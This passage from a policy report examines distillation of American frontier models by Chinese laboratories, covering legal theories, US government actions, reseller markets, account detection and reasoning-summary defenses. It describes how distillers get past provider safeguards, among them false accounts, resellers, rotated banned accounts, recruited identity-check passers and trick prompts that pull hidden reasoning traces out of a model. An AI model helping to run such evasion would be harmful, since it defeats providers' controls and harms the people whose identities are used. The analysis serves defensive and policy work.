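If the provider won, the court would still have to set damages. The distiller paid for its tokens, though perhaps at a discount, so the provider's main loss would be business that went to a better competing model. To calculate that loss, the provider would need to show how much training on its answers had improved the model, and nobody has measured this for any of the Chinese flagship models.

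The law firm Winston & Strawn nevertheless considered breach of contract a more promising claim against DeepSeek than copyright, patents or trade secrets. This is compatible with Henderson and Lemley's scepticism, because a weak contract claim can still be stronger than the alternatives.

### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright in the United States requires a human author. When a model writes an answer, nobody at the company that owns it chooses the words, and any human contribution is more likely to come from the user who wrote the prompt. Most providers also claim no ownership of their models' outputs, and some explicitly assign whatever rights exist to the user, which weakens any copyright claim they might bring against a competitor.

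A developer could try to claim copyright in the model itself. Henderson and Lemley doubt this would work, because the weights are set by an automatic training process and are purely functional. The software that runs a model probably qualifies for protection, but someone who distills through an API copies neither the weights nor the software.

A provider could also argue that its training data is a protected collection and that the model's answers derive from it. Authors and publishers make a similar argument against AI companies, that a model trained on their books is itself an infringing copy. If OpenAI or Anthropic won a distillation case this way, the ruling would strengthen the lawsuits against that company.

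Trade-secret law offers a better argument. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It forbids acquiring such information by "improper means", which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made).

A capable model is plainly worth a great deal to a competitor. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, contrasts a reported cost of more than $2 billion to develop GPT-5 with about $6 million for R1. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the first figure covers a model's whole development and the second covers only the extra computing for training.

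Trade secret law is hard to apply to model outputs because a provider sends ordinary answers to any customer who pays, so it can hardly call them secret. In an interview with Harvard Law Today about DeepSeek, a lawyer named Tompros said that rapidly querying ChatGPT would not amount to espionage or trade secret theft, though it might support some other legal claim.

Hidden reasoning traces are a more promising basis for a claim, because the provider withholds them. If a company opens accounts under false names and uses trick prompts to extract a model's hidden traces, it has obtained secret information by deception, so both elements of the claim seem to be present. Anthropic says Alibaba did something similar.

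A distiller could reply that it had only reverse-engineered a product on public sale. It could also say it never obtained the real traces, since the reasoning Claude reconstructs on request may differ from the reasoning it originally used. The theory is probably the best of the intellectual-property claims, but it would cover only part of the reported activity, because a developer that used Claude to grade answers or clean data would not have taken any hidden reasoning.

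### Computer crime and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer system without authorisation or exceeding the authorisation given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the Act merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. A customer who pays for Claude under its own name and trains a model on the answers therefore probably does not violate the Act, even though it breaks the terms of service.

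CNAS thinks that distillers who use fraudulent credentials may violate the Act, whereas Henderson and Lemley expected the Act to be of little use to AI companies. They disagree less than it seems, because they were mainly concerned with different people: Henderson and Lemley with users who break the terms, and CNAS with people who use false identities or stolen passwords. The case is strongest against someone who logs in with a stolen password, and less clear against someone who opens and pays for a new account under a false name.

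In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The service worked much like the resellers that distillers use, although its customers used it to make sexual deepfakes rather than to distill models. The defendants Microsoft named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS cites the case as an example of how hard such networks are to reach.

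Wire fraud, the crime of using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception, may fit the campaigns better. CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials to reach American models could qualify, and that selling such credentials may be a crime in many countries. A prosecutor would mainly need to prove that the distiller lied to get access, and would not need to prove that anyone owned Claude's answers or that distillation was unlawful.

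In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wants the government to punish Chinese companies for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. Fedasiuk argues that a general ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. The laboratories already collect the kind of evidence that a fraud case needs, such as false identities and shared payment methods, but they can rarely observe what a competitor trains on.

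But the person who lied is often not the developer. If a reseller opened the accounts, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew about the deception or took part in it. That would be relatively easy to show for MiniMax if Anthropic is right that MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company. It would be much harder for a developer that bought a set of logs from a data vendor.

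### Why the laboratories have not sued

The labs have taken their complaints to the public and to Congress rather than to court. In a June 2026 letter to senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of breaking its terms of service but, as Gizmodo noted, not of anything definitively illegal. Reuters said in November that distillation is not illegal.

The risk of losing is a more likely reason for not suing than the cost, since the companies concerned are among the richest in the world. The terms now deter cautious firms because no court has ruled on them, and a defeat would end that uncertainty. A lawsuit could also force a laboratory to disclose how it detects distillers, and perhaps how it collected its own training data.

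Winning a lawsuit might not help much either. An American court can order a company in China to pay damages or stop using a model, but it has few ways to enforce the order. Prosecutors can ask other governments for help against resellers, but CNAS notes that resellers often operate where enforcement is uneven and can reopen under new corporate names. The Chinese government, which defends distillation as a normal technique, is unlikely to help much. Courts also couldn't recall copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

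Alibaba is easier to reach through US courts than most competitors. Anthropic pointed out in its letter that Alibaba's shares trade in New York, that it does business in the United States and that it is subject to American regulators, so a US court might be able to enforce a judgment against it. Anthropic has also attributed by far the most exchanges to Alibaba. If any laboratory tests its terms in court, Alibaba would be an obvious defendant.

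### Who obeys the terms

The terms matter most to organisations that can be sued or embarrassed, such as large American companies and universities. Even among these, compliance is far from universal. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca on answers from one of OpenAI's models, and others published large collections of GPT's answers for anyone to train on. But the terms do worry people. Henderson and Lemley mention a news report that a prominent researcher had left Google because it was training on ChatGPT's output, which Google denied.

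OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lets users limit themselves to models whose developers permit distillation. CNAS points out that users have to turn this setting on themselves, so it helps those who want to follow the rules but doesn't stop anyone else.

Terms of service can hold back the open developers who obey them without slowing the best open models. Suppose, for illustration, that two open developers are equally good and that training on closed models' outputs would save each of them three months. One obeys the terms, and the other buys logs of those outputs from a reseller. The first falls up to three months behind, though it can recover some of the loss if the second publishes its model under a licence that permits distillation. The gap between open and closed models does not change, because the second developer still makes the best open model.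 In practice, the leading open models come mostly from Chinese companies that American courts can hardly reach, so terms of service are more likely to hold back American and European open developers than to widen the gap.

### What the US government has done

The US government has addressed the dispute mainly through memoranda, warnings and draft laws. The table lists the main steps and their status in early December 2026.

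| Step | Date in 2026 | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft bill (H.R. 8283) | 15 April | none unless it becomes law | approved by a House committee; no enactment reported |
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | 23 April | instructs federal agencies; no penalties for distillers | issued; agencies have since published advice |
| Presidential memorandum on national security | 5 June | instructs federal agencies; no penalties for distillers | issued |
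| Plan to blacklist DeepSeek and over 100 other firms | reported in June | would have restricted exports to them | not carried out |
| Talks in Chengdu | July | none | no concrete Chinese commitment |
| Treasury's threat of sanctions | 21 July | none by itself | no sanctions for distillation reported |
| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | 5 August | none unless it becomes law | sent to a Senate committee; no enactment reported |
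| Advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI | 8 September | advice only | published |

NSTM-4 was the US government's first formal policy statement on distillation. Michael Kratsios of the White House addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies. It accused foreign organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but it named no companies (Defense One, 2026).

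According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memo committed the administration to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Uren found the last commitment almost comical because the government had promised only to explore measures, not to take any. But the next day, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

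The memo had no obvious deterrent effect. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described in its June letter began on 22 April, the day before Kratsios signed the memo, and continued until 5 June. Anthropic's later count for Alibaba, covering May to July, was several times larger.

On 5 June, President Trump issued a broader national security memorandum. Caixin Global reports that it required agencies to work with private companies to protect AI models from distillation. According to Government Executive (2026), it directed the defence secretary and the director of the NSA to help companies prevent the theft or copying of advanced models. Like NSTM-4, it gave orders to officials and did not make distillation an offence.

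### Exchanges with China

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that US Commerce Department officials had raised the collection of American models' outputs and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting in cases of actual intellectual-property theft but made no specific promise.

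That offer committed China to little. Even American lawyers doubt that a model's ordinary answers count as anyone's intellectual property, so Chinese officials could accept the principle and still deny that it covered most distillation. An American request focused on false identities and stolen credentials would have been harder to answer this way.

Relations worsened after Moonshot presented Kimi K3. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Fedasiuk quotes him as saying the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, presumably meaning traces of their outputs. According to CSET, the Ministry of Commerce's denial was the Chinese government's first direct response.

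The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on 8 September. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice for American water utilities, lists the six companies the agencies accused: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Reuters report in Daily Maverick (2026) quotes the agencies as saying the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered the campaigns.

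The agencies told American developers to take "immediate action", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. They suggested changing the answers sent to suspected distillers and sharing information about distillation campaigns. They also acknowledged that the technique is common in legitimate work, as Johnson reported for CyberScoop. Developers were free to ignore the advice, and the accused companies faced no penalty.

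China objected the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). By 18 September, China was also warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to hold back Chinese AI models. The warning had no legal effect, but it showed that China might retaliate against sanctions.

The timing suggests Washington was using distillation partly as a bargaining tool. The Next Web noted that NSTM-4 appeared three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and the September advisory came shortly before Xi was due to visit the United States. The issue was still a source of friction before the two leaders' expected meeting in Shenzhen in November.

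### Blacklisting and sanctions

The US government came closest to punishing a distiller in June 2026. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send restricted American goods, software or technology to a company on the list. According to Uren, the administration did not go ahead because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

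Blacklisting DeepSeek might not have affected its distillation much. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department does not currently treat answers sent through an API as a controlled item, so the listing might not have prohibited an American provider from supplying them. A proposed law, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over such access. But Anthropic says DeepSeek was already using fraudulent accounts, and checking customers' names against a blacklist does not catch a company that hides its name.

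The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president a more powerful option. CNAS wants an executive order under this Act that would allow two kinds of penalty. The milder one would forbid American companies to provide AI services to a named organisation. The harsher one would freeze the organisation's property in the United States and bar Americans from most dealings with it. CNAS proposes starting with the harsher penalty for resellers and the milder one for Chinese developers, then freezing the developers' property too if they continue.

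Full sanctions would restrict a company's access to Claude or GPT, and could also cut it off from American customers, investors and payment systems. That might make distillation too risky for a business such as Alibaba. But sanctions would also hurt American firms. Just Security warns that they would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and create legal problems for companies that have built products on Chinese open models.

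Uren doubts that the government will accept these costs or that it has enough leverage over China to succeed. In Uren's view, the resellers are too profitable to suppress, because their customers include students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models but lifted them at the end of June. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese developers from distilling those models, but only because they kept almost everyone from using them.

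### The bills in Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga's bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the government to name distillers publicly. A draft of the bill targeted organisations in China and Russia, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, a week after its introduction.

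Under the bill, as Just Security describes it, the government would have 180 days to determine which organisations had distilled American frontier models without permission and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. It would report to Congress 30 days later, update the report every year for three years and publish a list of the offenders. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their property.

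Just Security considers the president's discretion over sanctions a strength, because a president can offer to withhold them in return for better behaviour. The objection is that the government already has most of these powers and has chosen not to use them. If a lack of legal authority were the only obstacle, DeepSeek would probably already be on the Entity List.

The reports could be more useful than the sanctions. Just Security expects them to examine how much each Chinese laboratory relies on distillation, which the public evidence does not show. They might draw on classified intelligence and so could add to the accusations made by closed-model laboratories. Even so, officials could not see how good a Chinese model would have been without training on closed models' outputs.

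The Senate bill, the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act, has similar aims. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim introduced it on 5 August with Tim Scott and Catherine Cortez Masto. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty (2026) said the bill would expose foreign distillers, help companies detect them, and authorise export controls and financial sanctions. According to PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act*, the Commerce Department would run the programme and have 210 days to publish a guide to detecting and stopping distillation.

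The Senate referred the bill to its banking committee. The bill has better prospects than most new bills because Scott chairs that committee and the four sponsors are two Republicans and two Democrats. But both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. According to Just Security in April, the House bill might pass as part of the annual defence bill.

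The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports Huizenga's bill but wants amendments. One would cover American agencies, which also distill commercial models they have bought or licensed. The centre considers this entirely different from fraud and wants Congress to say so explicitly. Military users have a particular reason to distill, because commercial models refuse to answer up to 98 per cent of some kinds of military question.

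Neither bill would have a quick effect. If Huizenga's became law on 1 January 2027, the government would have until the end of June to identify the distillers and until the end of July to report to Congress. Any sanctions that depended on those findings would come later. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months by most estimates, so Chinese developers could release at least one more generation of models in that time.

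## Can frontier firms keep distillers from getting access?

Frontier firms can make access slower and more expensive for distillers, but have not kept them out. Their controls work against a company that signs up under its own name. The large campaigns of 2026 used false accounts and proxy resellers, and some developers bought other people's conversations without opening an account. Only withholding a model from the public seems to have worked completely.

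### Country blocks and ownership rules

A new customer first has to be in a permitted country. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that ChatGPT is unavailable in China too. Opening a Claude account requires a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address, according to Qian (2026), who studied the Chinese market in Claude access for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Many people get past these requirements. Singapore used more Claude per person than any other country in April 2026, and Qian hints that many of the users were in China. Qian was also still using Claude from mainland China without triggering an identity check.

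Until September 2025, a Chinese company could avoid the country block by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route. The new rule excludes any organisation that is majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported country, wherever it operates. If a Beijing firm owns 60 per cent of a company in Singapore, neither may use Claude. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data with the state, and that they could distil Claude to improve their own models.

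TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the ban as the first public move by a major American AI firm to exclude customers based on ownership, and reported that it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The Decoder reported that the ban might cover companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

The rule did not stop Alibaba, which Anthropic says ran its largest campaign the following spring through false accounts. But it made enforcement simpler, because no part of Alibaba may now hold an account. Anthropic can close any account it traces to the company without proving distillation.

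### Identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian says Claude was the first major consumer AI service to do this. Most customers never see the check, but Anthropic can require it when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It had already tightened verification for educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most.

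An identity check can show that a real person opened an account, but not who will use it. Qian reports, from informal conversations and desk research, that suppliers recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. Nobody has measured how common this is. The closest precedent is a black market around Worldcoin, a project that scans irises to prove its users are human. Dealers there sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. Criminals can reuse a person's face and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts, so the recruits may suffer more than any AI company does.

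### Usage limits

Providers also limit how much each account can use. This can slow a distiller they have not identified, because the distiller needs more accounts to collect the same amount of data. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use the maximum, subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest, and single accounts with the traffic of a whole company.

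The table shows the average load per account in four cases. The figures are Anthropic's, and Uren reports the number of accounts in the second case.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 | 860 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
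| Moonshot's forwarded requests | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 | 6 |

A limit of 100 exchanges a day would have forced Alibaba to use 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500. The other three averages are well below that limit, but they understate how heavily active accounts were used, because bans presumably ended some accounts early. Programmers would be unlikely to accept a much lower limit, because their coding agents can send hundreds of requests a day.

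### Finding the distillers among ordinary customers

CNAS sorts the clues that can expose a distiller into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who holds and pays for the account, where the requests come from, and how the account behaves over time. Resellers can disguise the last three but not the prompts, because the model has to read them. However, a single prompt rarely proves anything. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which could come from any office worker. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

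Even a very accurate detector does badly if it judges accounts one at a time, because distillers are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 100 million accounts and distillers use 5,000 of them. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the distilling accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. It will flag 4,750 distilling accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, so the probability that a flagged account belongs to a distiller is

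4,750 / (4,750 + 99,995) ≈ 4.5%.

If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lose about 21 honest customers for each distilling account it closed. Asking flagged customers for identification would do less harm, which is a good reason to use flags to trigger identity checks.

Judging accounts in groups works much better. Suppose the provider can sort all its accounts into groups of 20 that share a payment method or send requests at coordinated times, and that the distilling accounts fill 250 of these groups. It investigates a group only if the detector flags at least three of its accounts. A distilling group will almost certainly meet this test. If the detector's errors are independent, the probability that an innocent group meets it is about

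(20 × 19 × 18 / 6) × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0000011,

or roughly one in 900,000. With 5 million innocent groups, the provider gets about six false alarms and 250 correct ones, so about 98 per cent of the flagged groups are distillers.

In practice, errors would be correlated within a group of accounts. A software company that compares AI models for its clients might trigger the detector on all 20 of its accounts. If one innocent group in 10,000 does this, there will be another 500 false alarms, and only a third of the flagged groups will be distillers. That share is still far higher than 4.5 per cent, and a team of investigators could examine the 750 flagged groups by hand.

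Resellers make it harder to group related accounts. The network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic found in February mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, warns that mixed traffic makes malicious activity difficult to detect. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a suspicious network so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together.

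A provider also can't group accounts that are hidden from it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. Commercial routing services send requests under their own credentials, which hides the customer. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, distillers have software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. A campaign spread over three companies may look like three small, ordinary customers.

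CNAS therefore wants American developers, cloud companies and routing services to share evidence of suspected distillation. Each would convert suspicious prompts into hashes, short codes that the other companies could compare without seeing the text. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, so they would need a type that gives similar prompts similar codes. The companies also worry that sharing could break competition law or the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of customers' records, so CNAS recommends that the government issue guidance on what they may share. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some information through it, but xAI was not a member when CNAS published its paper in June 2026.

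### Bans and cut-offs

A ban works best against a company that uses its own name. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools, while OpenAI said testing competitors' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic still allowed access for benchmarking and safety tests. The ban ended OpenAI's open use of Claude for other work, but is unlikely to have slowed the company much, since it had its own frontier models.

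Alibaba did not depend on accounts in its own name. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Z.ai rotated through 273 accounts in ten days during one campaign to collect reasoning traces.

CNAS found that one large reseller, which claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating costs. How well bans deter distillers depends on how quickly they come. If a replacement account costs $30 and lasts for 1,000 exchanges, bans add 3 cents to each exchange. An exchange with 5,000 output tokens costs 25 cents at $50 per million tokens, so bans raise the cost by 12 per cent. To double the cost, the provider would have to ban each account within 120 exchanges. The $30 is a guess, but the calculation shows how a provider can ban thousands of accounts and barely affect a distiller's budget.

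### Who buys from the resellers?

AI companies are only some of the resellers' customers. Qian found that the buyers include professors, students, technology workers, independent developers and hobbyists, as well as businesses and smaller resellers. The services, which Chinese users call "transfer stations", take payment in yuan. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, summarised an investigation that found buyers wanted low prices, a way around country blocks and, in some cases, data for distillation.

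Resellers in China sell access to American models quite openly. One occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold such access, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. The leading seller of Claude access that CNAS found on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 sales.

Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security firm Team Cymru found 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. There may be fewer resellers than servers, because one business can run many servers. Most of the first 10,867 used the same free program, whose sponsors include 15 sellers of model access and two sellers of accounts.

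Team Cymru also watched 17 servers that connected directly to Anthropic's API. They sent 58 times as much data as they received, which the firm thought might indicate large-scale automated querying. But it could not read the requests, so it could not confirm distillation. Ordinary coding agents might produce a similar ratio, since they send long files and the earlier conversation with each request and often receive a short reply. Team Cymru's measurements are good evidence of a large resale market, but they do not show how much of it serves distillers.

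### Why access is so cheap

According to Qian, resellers usually charge 1 yuan (about 14 cents) for usage that would cost $1 at Anthropic's prices. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) reports even lower prices, with a median discount of 97.8 per cent at the cheapest reseller.

Part of the saving comes from resellers getting access cheaply. They collect free trial credit, buy unused allowances, exploit corporate and educational discounts, and split subscriptions among several customers. Splitting a subscription is profitable because a $200 monthly plan includes far more usage than $200 buys through the API. Some accounts cost the reseller almost nothing because somebody paid for them with a stolen card, though Qian could not establish how many.

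Resellers also cheat their customers. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 of these services and found that many secretly substituted other models. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own service. Customers may also pay for more tokens than they need, because switching between accounts often loses the stored context that makes later requests cheaper.

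Substitution is a problem for distillers too, since they could pay for Claude's answers and receive Qwen's. The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillers check the quality of the answers they collect, in case a provider has tampered with them. The same checks should expose a crude substitution.

### Logs as a product

A reseller's server can record everything that passes through it. For a coding agent, the log may include the programmer's request, the relevant files, each attempt and the solution the programmer accepted. These records suit post-training well, and the reseller's customers have already paid to produce them.

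Several Chinese developers told Qian that resellers offer cheap access mainly to attract customers, and profit mostly by selling logs. In an invented example, a reseller pays $20 for some usage, sells it for $14 and then sells the logs for $10, losing $6 on access but making $4 overall. Qian could not verify that resellers sell logs systematically, but collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face with no clear source.

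Anthropic's September report, published four months after Qian's study, provided some of the missing evidence. It reported that SenseTime bought from data vendors and that MiniMax had its own reseller, which let MiniMax collect logs without buying them. These two cases show that Chinese AI developers take part in the trade, but not how large it is.

Access controls can do little about a developer that buys conversation logs from a reseller, because the requests in those logs come from ordinary users. A frontier firm can close the reseller's accounts, but it can't recover conversations the reseller has already saved.

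Logs are still less useful to a distiller than direct access. A buyer of logs cannot choose the questions or ask Claude to grade its student model's attempts, and it has to search through a lot of routine work for useful examples. Controls that push a distiller from using accounts to buying logs probably reduce what it gains, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Could governments shut the market down?

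Uren thinks frontier firms could not keep distillers out. The argument relies on Qian's finding that hardly anyone runs the whole supply chain. One business registers accounts, another supplies phone numbers, a third handles payments and a fourth resells access. If the authorities close one, the others can supply a replacement, and Qian says a new reseller can be running within hours. Ordinary users would keep the market profitable even if AI companies stopped distilling. Uren therefore expects the market to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban on access to the models.

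A month earlier, CNAS was more optimistic. It found that resellers' servers were concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, and proposed working with the police there, blacklisting resellers and warning banks about their payments. It also suggested that providers look more closely at any newcomer that shared staff, servers or payment channels with a blacklisted business, to stop that business from reopening under a new name. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) also argues that Washington has the tools to pursue resellers.

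Team Cymru's later figures support Uren on one point. The first 10,867 servers were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so pressure on a few hosting companies would not be enough. Payments may be a better target. Customers pay resellers through WeChat and Alipay, which American authorities can hardly reach, but resellers that pay for Claude with genuine cards have to use the international banking system.

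Governments could slow distillation without abolishing the market, but making it more expensive might not be enough. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $38 million at full price, or $3.8 million with a 90 per cent discount. Losing that discount could stop a start-up but probably not Alibaba. Limiting the supply of accounts might hurt Alibaba more, because it needs thousands at once. A reseller that can supply that many is also easier to notice than one that serves a few dozen hobbyists.

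Uren accepts that penalising named AI companies is more promising than a campaign against resellers, but doubts that the US government will do it. Just Security also calls for government action, arguing that technical defences alone will not deter Chinese laboratories. The disagreement here is mainly about whether the government will use its powers.

### Models that the public cannot use

Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public. All the campaigns in its September report targeted generally available models. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing software, and has announced an expansion to about 150 more. It could have missed an attempt, but a few hundred known organisations are much easier to monitor than millions of unknown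 users. Staff can vet each organisation before granting access, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them would rarely produce a false alarm.

Withholding a model protects it only until the provider sells a comparable one to everyone. It also denies honest customers the model and costs the provider revenue, so a company that depends on sales can't withhold all its best work for long. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted significant data from it.

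The US government's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month were more extreme, shutting out ordinary customers as well as any distillers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By 3 July, Uren was betting that resellers were already working to get it to their Chinese customers.

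## Can a model's outputs be made less useful for training?

Providers can make outputs somewhat less useful for training, but nobody has found a method that stops a determined distiller without harming customers. They already hide most of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that this reduces what a student model learns. The benefit may not last, because the student can make up much of the difference through reinforcement learning. Few methods that alter the text more aggressively have moved beyond research papers, and the main independent tests of them used small models and mathematics problems.

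### What a student needs and a customer does not

An answer good enough to help a customer is usually good enough to train a student model. According to *DistillGuard*, a provider cannot tell a distiller's query from a legitimate one. The Frontier Model Forum describes five common ways of collecting training data from a model's outputs and acknowledges that all of them also have harmless uses.

A defence therefore has to remove something that the student needs and the customer does not. A customer who asks how long a pump will take to empty a tank needs only the answer and a line or two of working, so the provider loses little by withholding the false starts that would help a student. But a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the steps. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* uses this example to argue that leaving information out of answers is rarely practical,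 because customers would move to a competitor whose model was less protected but easier to use.

Grading leaves even less to remove, because a provider cannot spoil a score without giving honest customers wrong grades.

Providers can most easily remove features that few customers use. Many used to show API customers the probabilities of individual tokens, but have restricted this because it helps people extract a model's abilities. Anthropic used to let customers write the opening words of Claude's reply, but removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that providers now treat such design choices as security decisions.

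### Hiding and summarising the reasoning

The most widely used defence is to withhold the reasoning trace. OpenAI has shown customers only summaries of its reasoning models' traces since its o-series, and Anthropic has summarised Claude's since Claude 4. A summary gives the customer a rough idea of how the model reached its answer but omits most of the text that a student model would imitate.

Coding agents reveal some of their reasoning outside the trace, in remarks between actions such as "Let me check that file next". Anthropic began summarising these remarks too with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces every remark of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report.

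Anthropic tested the two kinds of summary by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts from its service. With the defences in place, the fine-tuned models gained clearly less on tests of agentic coding and hacking, while results in biology were mixed. But Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. It also set a low threshold for success, counting a campaign as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in a dangerous skill. At its peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba could have collected that many transcripts in less than two hours, even if each took 20 exchanges.

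Summaries also inconvenience honest developers. In a forum post titled *Fable 5 as an agent*, a developer complained that only the last text in each turn was certain to arrive as the model wrote it. The post, which quotes Amazon's guide for cloud customers, says that users could not turn the summaries off and that Anthropic's own documentation did not mention them. A developer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file may have only a paraphrase to read. Hidden reasoning also makes models harder for outside researchers to study.

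A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, even when the provider hides that reasoning from the customer. Anthropic's API therefore sends the reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's program returns it with the next message. Distillers and academic researchers have still recovered hidden reasoning through providers' APIs, and the providers have since tightened their systems.

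Anthropic's main response is a rule it calls preserved thinking. An API request now fails unless each encrypted block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the rule covers every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On several of these models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can reuse it, so a distiller who loses one account cannot easily continue its saved transcripts on another.

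Many legitimate programs also change earlier parts of a conversation. They may shorten a long history to save money or add a tool halfway through a task. Their developers can let the API discard the affected reasoning instead of returning an error, but the model then has to work without it and may write many more tokens. Anthropic offers approved ways to make the most common changes, so most developers will probably just have to change some of their code. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps do not have to do anything.

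### Do summaries work against a student that keeps training?

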